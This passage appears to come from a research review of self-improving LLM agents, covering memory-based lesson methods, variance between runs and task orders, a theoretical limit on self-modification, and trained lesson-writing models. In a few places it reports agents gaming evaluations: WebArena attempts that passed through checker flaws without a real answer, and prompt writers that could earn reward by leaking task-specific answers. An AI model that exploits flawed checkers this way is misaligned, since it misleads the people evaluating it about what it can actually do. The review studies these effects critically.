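An agent can also accumulate lessons without changing how it plays. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared people with four learning agents, including ReasoningBank and EvoTest, in three games. Each game has a tempting but poor strategy. In Othello, for instance, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later.

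The researchers recruited 32 people, who played 709 games in total. They measured learning by how often a player avoided the tempting move when it was clearly bad, and by more specific skills. Most people improved within a few games. In Four in a Row, all 12 players chose the best move more often at the end than at the start. In a game about trapping a cat, all nine players got better at lengthening its escape route.

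Over 128 episodes of each game, the agents sometimes improved for a while and then got worse again. Their notes contained sensible principles, such as checking for threats or keeping future moves open, but the agents kept making similar mistakes. In Four in a Row, an agent might correctly explain that it should block a line and then miscalculate where its piece would land.

A longer list of principles won't help an agent that can't work out the result of a move. This may be a different problem from learning wrong lessons, because the advice was often right. The contrast with people is probably somewhat exaggerated, because human play is reported as the median of 9 to 12 players, which smooths out the ups and downs still visible in each agent's curve.

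### The same experiment can give different answers

If early luck shapes an agent's memory, one run may be a poor measure of how well a method works. Ye and colleagues ran two memory methods, AWM and ReasoningBank, three times each with GPT-5-mini on WebArena, VisualWebArena (which adds images) and SCUBA (office software). In 17 of the 24 combinations of method and task group, results varied more between runs than they did without memory. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

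ReasoningBank's memory made results more variable in more than half of the cases with GPT-5-mini (8 of 12) and GPT-OSS-120B (7 of 12), but in fewer than half with Gemini 2.5 Pro (5 of 12).

Task order made a larger difference. Researchers usually run WebArena's tasks in numerical order, which puts easier tasks first on some sites. In that order, ReasoningBank raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 54.8% without memory to 56.3%. In two shuffled orders, the rates with ReasoningBank were 49.8% and 50.7%, on average 4.5 points below the rate without memory. This is probably because an agent that starts with easy tasks collects sound lessons before it reaches the hard ones.

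| WebArena success rate | No memory | ReasoningBank, usual order | ReasoningBank, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6% | 40.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |

ReasoningBank scored slightly higher on VisualWebArena when the tasks were shuffled than in their usual order. Ye and colleagues report only one set of results for the agent without memory, and assume that task order doesn't affect it. That assumption may not hold if earlier tasks change the websites.

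Part of the problem was that the model writing the lessons lacked information about what the agent could do. For example, it kept recommending programming interfaces to an agent that could use only a browser. Ye and colleagues gave the model the scoring rules and error messages, and told it to avoid such advice. By their calculation, this recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, but the agent still did worse than it had without memory.

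Even ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain in the usual order could be due to chance. If memory had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear about 23% of the time ($p=0.23$). With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and $p$ fell to 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the original ReasoningBank experiment, the gain was 7.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ye and colleagues found a gain of 2.0 points with the same model but a different harness and more tasks.

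The GitLab results show how misleading single runs can be. The standard deviation between runs was 2.0 points without memory and 3.3 with ReasoningBank. The difference between one run of each therefore has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2.0^2+3.3^2}\approx 3.9$$

points. Two single runs could easily make the measured gain of 5.4 points look like 1 or 9.

Scores also vary between runs for agents without memory. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 records of agents repairing software. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise. Many gains in research on learning agents are about that size.

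### A limit on self-modification

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when an agent that keeps changing itself can still learn from data. The agent chooses from a family of prediction rules, and a change to the agent can enlarge that family. Let $\mathcal{G}$ contain every rule the agent could reach through changes it would accept. The *VC dimension* of $\mathcal{G}$, a measure of its flexibility, is the largest number of cases for which its rules can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers.

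The main theorem is that the agent can learn reliably from enough examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if

$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G})\le K<\infty$$

for some fixed $K$. If this holds, the rule that fits $m$ examples best has a true error rate $R$ close to the lowest in the family. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\hat h)\le \inf_{h\in\mathcal{G}}R(h)+2c\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

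where $c$ is a constant. Doubling the flexibility $K$ roughly doubles the number of examples needed for the same guarantee.

One of their examples is a program that separates two classes with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves the score it uses to judge itself on the data it has. Without a limit on the degree, the program can eventually fit any set of labels, including random ones, so a good fit no longer guarantees anything about new cases.

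The theorem assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed source, that the loss from any error is bounded, and that the agent changes one kind of component at a time. Real agents break the first assumption, because their actions determine which records they collect and their tasks change over time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say such cases need different mathematics.

The condition is also less restrictive than it sounds, because an agent with fixed weights and a limited prompt can't become infinitely flexible. A family of $N$ rules has a VC dimension of at most $\log_2 N$, so if the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 allow a dimension of at most about 35,000. The theorem then guarantees that learning is possible, but the guarantee could require tens of thousands of examples. Real agents may need far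 fewer, since they write sensible lessons and not random text. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the decline that Song and colleagues observed.

It offers a practical rule for accepting changes. The agent adopts a change only if the new version stays within a preset limit on flexibility and its error on separate validation data falls by at least $2\varepsilon_V+\tau$, where $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest likely gap between measured and true error. The measurements for the old and new versions could each be off by that much in opposite directions, so the $2\varepsilon_V$ margin ensures that, with high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least $\tau$.

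SkillOpt's validation test has no such margin. On 50 validation tasks with a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so a small rise may well be due to chance.

### Loops that keep improving

Errors don't always build up. Hippo was still well ahead after 400 tasks, and Dong and colleagues' agents improved again when they repeated their cycle of play and training. Ross and colleagues prove that when an expert corrects the learner, enough rounds produce a policy whose extra cost grows only in proportion to $uT$. In these loops, the agent is repeatedly corrected by something outside its own judgment, whether a game's responses, the results of running code or an expert. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, proving that expected improvement requires a non-trivial verifier, roughly a check that can distinguish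 better outputs from worse ones.

Agents can fail to improve even when they know whether each attempt succeeded. Ye and colleagues gave their agents the true result of every task, but the agents still got worse when the tasks were shuffled. On WebArena, Song and colleagues gave AWM and ReasoningBank the official results and even the reference answers, but with GPT-5.6 Sol both scored within 0.2 points of the agent without memory.

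An agent can get a correct result by a bad method. Hippo's judge flagged 412 of 7,937 successful WebArena attempts as flukes. In nearly half of them, the reference answer involved "N/A" and the agent had passed without giving a final answer. When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with plain success-or-failure labels, the success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points on all five sites. The drop was largest on the map site, where Ye and colleagues' agent had learned to rely on the haversine formula.

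## Can an agent be trained to write lessons that transfer?

Most of the models that wrote lessons in the experiments so far had never practiced the job. Their instructions told them to find the cause of a failure or to keep the advice general, and nothing penalized a lesson that sounded right but later misled the agent. Reinforcement learning can supply that penalty. A lesson writer proposes several versions of a lesson, an agent attempts some tasks with each version in its context, and training makes the writer more likely to produce versions like those that led to high scores. The reward for a lesson $\ell$ is

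$$R(\ell)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r(x_j,\ell)$$

where $r(x_j,\ell)$ is the agent's score on task $x_j$ after reading the lesson. The choice of tasks decides what the writer learns. If the only task is the one the lesson came from, as in the second attempts of *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, then "the lamp is on desk 1" gets full marks. If the tasks are in other rooms, that lesson gets a low score, and training favors advice such as switching on a lamp while holding the object.

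A raw score can also mislead when the starting prompts differ. In *Learning to Self-Evolve*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare an edit that lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% with one that raises it from 30% to 60%. The harmful edit has the higher final score, so they reward the change in accuracy instead. With GRPO this makes no difference, because the algorithm only compares versions written from the same starting point. They trained a 4-billion-parameter writer on one collection of BIRD databases and had it write instructions for five databases from another collection. Average accuracy was 57.2% with the original prompt, 62.2% with the untrained writer, 65.2% with GPT-5 as the writer and 67.3% with the trained one. However, these tasks are single database queries and don't require an agent to act step by step.

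### Training a prompt writer

Shalev and colleagues tested trained writers in interactive environments, in a procedure called the In-context Training task. An agent tries each task in a batch of three or five once. The writer reads the agent's prompt and the full records of its attempts, then writes a new prompt. The agent uses it on a batch of new tasks, and the cycle repeats. The agent and the writer both start as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only the writer's weights change. MetaGym, a Python library released with the paper, runs the same loop in other environments.

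For each saved batch of tasks, the writer proposes eight prompts, the agent replays the batch with each one, and GRPO compares the results. The writer is told to produce a prompt that will help in future tasks, but its reward depends only on tasks the agent has already attempted. A prompt that revealed where objects were in those particular rooms would therefore score well, although this is harder to do when one prompt has to serve several tasks.

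The test requires transfer, since the success rates in the table are for kinds of task that the writers had not trained on. The ALFWorld writer trained on four kinds of task (placing an object, examining it under a lamp, cleaning it and heating it) and was tested on the other two. A second writer trained on MiniHack, a set of small dungeon rooms drawn in text symbols, where the agent had to cross a room or eat, wield or wear an item.

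| | Starting prompt | 3 records: untrained writer | 3 records: trained writer | 5 records: untrained writer | 5 records: trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: cool an object | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% | 38.8% | 48.0% |
| ALFWorld: place two objects | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 28.3% | 41.2% |
| MiniHack: dark room | 35.0% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 48.1% |
| MiniHack: read an item | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
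| MiniHack: put on an item | 24.8% | 26.6% | 30.0% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| MiniHack: zap an item | 10.4% | 18.8% | 14.1% | 23.1% | 27.8% |

Training helped in every comparison but one of the 12, zapping with three records, which was the hardest kind of task. GRPO has nothing to compare when the agent fails every task with all eight proposed prompts, which happens more often with small batches.

The trained writer beat the untrained one by an average of 3.4 points with three records and 8.5 with five. Part of the larger gain arises because the untrained writer did worse on five of the six kinds when it had more records to read. If each writer uses its better batch size, the trained one leads by 3.5 to 7.9 points.

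The comparison with the starting prompt is less reliable. Each writer produced ten prompts per run, and the best was selected and scored on the same tasks. For putting on an item, the starting prompt's score had a standard deviation of 5.2 points between runs. If all ten prompts were only as good as the starting prompt, the best would beat their average by about $1.54\times 5.2\approx 8$ points through luck and score 32.8%. The trained writer scored 30.0% with three records and 34.1% with five, only slightly above that figure. Luck can't explain the 35-point rise for cooling, though. *TextualRL* (2026), which also optimizes an agent's instructions, reports 62.5% on one benchmark's validation tasks and 47.1% on its test tasks, although the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

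Shalev and colleagues also report that prompts kept improving after the fourth turn, the last one covered in training. But their graph shows the best score so far, which can't fall even if later prompts are worse. If all ten prompts were equally good on average, the best one would come from the last six turns about 60% of the time. The actual shares were 55% and 45% in ALFWorld and 32.5% and 37.5% in MiniHack. Ties, which go to the earlier prompt, may explain part of the shortfall, but these figures are little evidence of continued improvement.

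### From dungeons to households

Cooling an object is similar to heating one, so training a writer on heating tasks also partly prepares it for cooling tasks. Shalev and colleagues therefore also tested the writers trained on MiniHack in ALFWorld, an environment not used in their training.

| ALFWorld task | 3 records: untrained | 3 records: MiniHack writer | 5 records: untrained | 5 records: MiniHack writer |
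|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place an object | 89.1% | 86.6% | 87.8% | 83.4% |
| Examine under a lamp | 66.2% | 64.6% | 61.5% | 73.1% |
| Clean | 56.7% | 39.6% | 50.7% | 57.8% |
| Heat | 25.0% | 19.4% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Cool | 42.4% | 27.6% | 38.8% | 34.0% |
| Place two objects | 34.6% | 25.4% | 28.3% | 35.0% |

With five records, training on MiniHack's dungeon tasks helped with four of the six kinds of household task and raised the average by 5.8 points. With three records, it hurt performance on all six and lowered the average by 8.5 points, even though the three-record writer had improved on three of the four new kinds of task in MiniHack.

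Even the five-record result is weaker than it looks, because the MiniHack writer clearly outperforms the untrained writer at its better batch size only on heating and lamp tasks. It does about as well on cleaning tasks and on tasks that require placing two objects, and worse on the other two task types.

### Training the reader as well

*Evolving-RL* (Fan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) rewards a lesson for its effect on other tasks. After an attempt, the model writes several lessons, and the system tests each on the original task and on the tasks with the most similar descriptions. The same model writes the lessons and acts on them, so training can improve either skill or both. Fan and colleagues trained the model on four kinds of ALFWorld task and kept two other kinds for testing (lamp tasks and placing two objects). Before the test, the model could practice on the two new kinds to collect lessons,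 but its weights no longer changed.

| Success rate | Familiar kinds, no lessons | Familiar kinds, with lessons | New kinds, no lessons | New kinds, with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.9% | 50.9% | 27.4% | 26.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 96.2% | 97.0% | 33.7% | 44.6% |
| Trained only to write lessons | 62.6% | 73.7% | 28.6% | 27.6% |
| Trained only to act with lessons | 98.2% | 97.8% | 70.3% | 69.7% |
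| Trained to do both | 97.4% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 88.6% |

The model trained only to write lessons improved a lot on familiar kinds of task and hardly at all on new ones. Its reward came from other tasks, but those were all of familiar kinds, so it learned to write lessons that transfer only to tasks of those kinds.

Fan and colleagues call this overfitting, but it may also happen because the agent reading the lessons is poor at acting. They gave lessons from the fully trained model to two other agents. On new kinds of task, these lessons raised the untrained model's success rate from 27.4% to 32.6% and the GRPO agent's from 33.7% to 62.9%. Good lessons therefore helped much less when the agent using them was poor at acting.

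The fully trained model scored 81.1% on new kinds of task without any lessons, so most of its improvement came from changes to its weights. Adding lessons raised the score by 7.5 points. Irrelevant lessons left the score about the same as with no lessons, so the content of the lessons mattered. The original ReasoningBank tests did not include this comparison.

On Mind2Web, lessons helped less in less familiar settings. They raised the share of correct actions by 6.7 points on new tasks, but by only 2.3 points in new domains and not at all on new websites.

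In *SkillOS*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on ReasoningBank, keep the agent's weights frozen and train only a separate model, the writer, to produce its lessons. During training, the agent works through a group of related tasks while the writer adds, revises and deletes lessons. The writer is rewarded mainly for the agent's success rate on the tasks after the first. On ALFWorld, an agent using Qwen3-8B succeeded 47.9% of the time without lessons, 53.1% with an untrained writer and 61.2% with a trained one. The trained writer also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 66.4% to 80.2%, although it had never worked with that model in training. When the writer was trained on groups of random tasks instead of related ones, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 57.3%.

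Lessons can thus transfer to a different agent, but the writer's skill is harder to transfer to a different environment. Ouyang and colleagues found that a writer trained on mathematics problems transferred particularly well to ALFWorld and WebShop. Writers trained in those two environments transferred less well, which the team attributes to lessons tied to the details of one environment.

### Learning to act and reflect together

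Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, also train one model to do both jobs, but with a different reward for reflection. After each attempt, the model estimates how much of the task it completed, judges whether it succeeded and writes a lesson. The estimate becomes a bonus:

$$R_{\mathrm{int}}=\max(0,\ \phi-\Phi_x)$$

Here $\phi$ is the estimated share of the task completed, and $\Phi_x$ is the highest average success rate of any earlier group of attempts at task $x$. Suppose the agent finds the right shirt, buys the wrong size and estimates its progress at 0.6. If the best earlier group succeeded 25% of the time, the bonus is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. Once a group has reached 75%, the same attempt gets no bonus. The agent can so learn from a promising failure early in training without still being rewarded for it later.

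The second kind of feedback is the lesson itself, which goes into a memory store. During training, the agent reads stored lessons in half its attempts and works without them in the other half, so that it keeps exploring. Retrieval favors lessons from similar tasks, lessons that preceded success and lessons the agent has rarely tried.

With Qwen2.5-7B, RetroAgent succeeded on 82.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 72.8% for the best earlier method, and solved 38.3% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 21.9%. Its lead was smaller in ALFWorld (95.6% against 90.8%) and Minesweeper (48.2% against 41.1%).

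Reflection accounts for only part of this gain. On WebShop, changing how GRPO adds up rewards over an episode was enough to raise the success rate from 66.9% to 74.7%, about half of RetroAgent's total gain over GRPO. The trained agent scored 77.1% without retrieving lessons, so it had absorbed much of the benefit into its weights.

RetroAgent rewards the model's reflection when the model correctly judges whether its attempt succeeded. Training then reinforces the whole reflection, including the lesson, whether or not the lesson later helps, so it doesn't train the model to write lessons that transfer. A lesson's usefulness affects only how often the system retrieves it. Training reflection this way still helped on WebShop, where switching it off lowered the success rate to 75.8%. But with Llama-3.1-8B, the version with trained reflection solved 24.5% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 39.1%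 for a version that reflected without this training.

Zhang and colleagues tested RetroAgent in unfamiliar settings, but only within the environments it had trained in. In new ALFWorld rooms, it succeeded 92.9% of the time on the first attempt and solved every task within three attempts. In Minesweeper, it trained on boards with three mines and continued to outperform competing methods on boards with up to five.

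### When the optimizer keeps notes too

A lesson writer could also improve without training, by keeping notes on its own work. Hu (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, using ACE, the method that maintains a playbook for the agent. Hu gave the optimizer, which updates the playbook, its own memory that lasted across tasks. In one version, the optimizer first built up this memory by retrying practice tasks.

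On AppWorld, neither version reliably outperformed its counterpart without the extra memory. With a smaller model, the extra memory led to a much larger playbook and worse results. AppWorld's tasks are related and use the same apps repeatedly, so an ordinary playbook may already capture most of what there is to learn.

Ordinary ACE didn't consistently help on Toolathlon, whose tasks are harder and more varied. Hu audited 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed to see what an agent could have learned from those failures. All 74 had problems in the benchmark, and only 35 also had good evidence of a fault in the agent's behavior. Because Hu chose tasks with many failures, these figures don't show how common such problems are across Toolathlon.

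The writer of a lesson therefore needs to check whether the agent was at fault before looking for the step that caused the failure, which models are already bad at finding. In the other 39 tasks, a lesson that blamed the agent would have had little evidence behind it, like the lesson one agent wrote after a faulty checker rejected "$0.00". Reinforcement learning doesn't remove this problem, because rewards from a faulty checker can train the writer to produce bad lessons.

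### Overfitting one level up

A trained writer can do well in a familiar environment without learning much from the records it reads. *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) trains a writer to adapt stored experience to each new task. In one ALFWorld example, the untrained writer produced a generic list of actions. Given the same input, the trained writer correctly said to go to the desk lamp and examine the bowl with it. It may have learned to find the important step in a record, or it may have learned only how lamp tasks work in ALFWorld.

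Testing the writer in a new environment would help distinguish these two explanations, because it should still be useful there if it can find the important step, but not if it has memorized ALFWorld's procedures. Replacing the records with unrelated ones would help even in ALFWorld. If the writer still produced the right procedure, it could not have learned it from what it had just read.

Shalev and colleagues reduced this risk by testing on new kinds of task, but a writer could still reuse general facts about ALFWorld, such as how its commands work. Their MiniHack writers had no such facts to reuse, and training helped them only at some batch sizes. So far, training has mostly moved the transfer problem from the lesson to its writer. Training a writer in many different environments might reduce the overfitting, as it seems to for agents, but Shalev, Fan and their colleagues tested only writers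 trained in a single environment.
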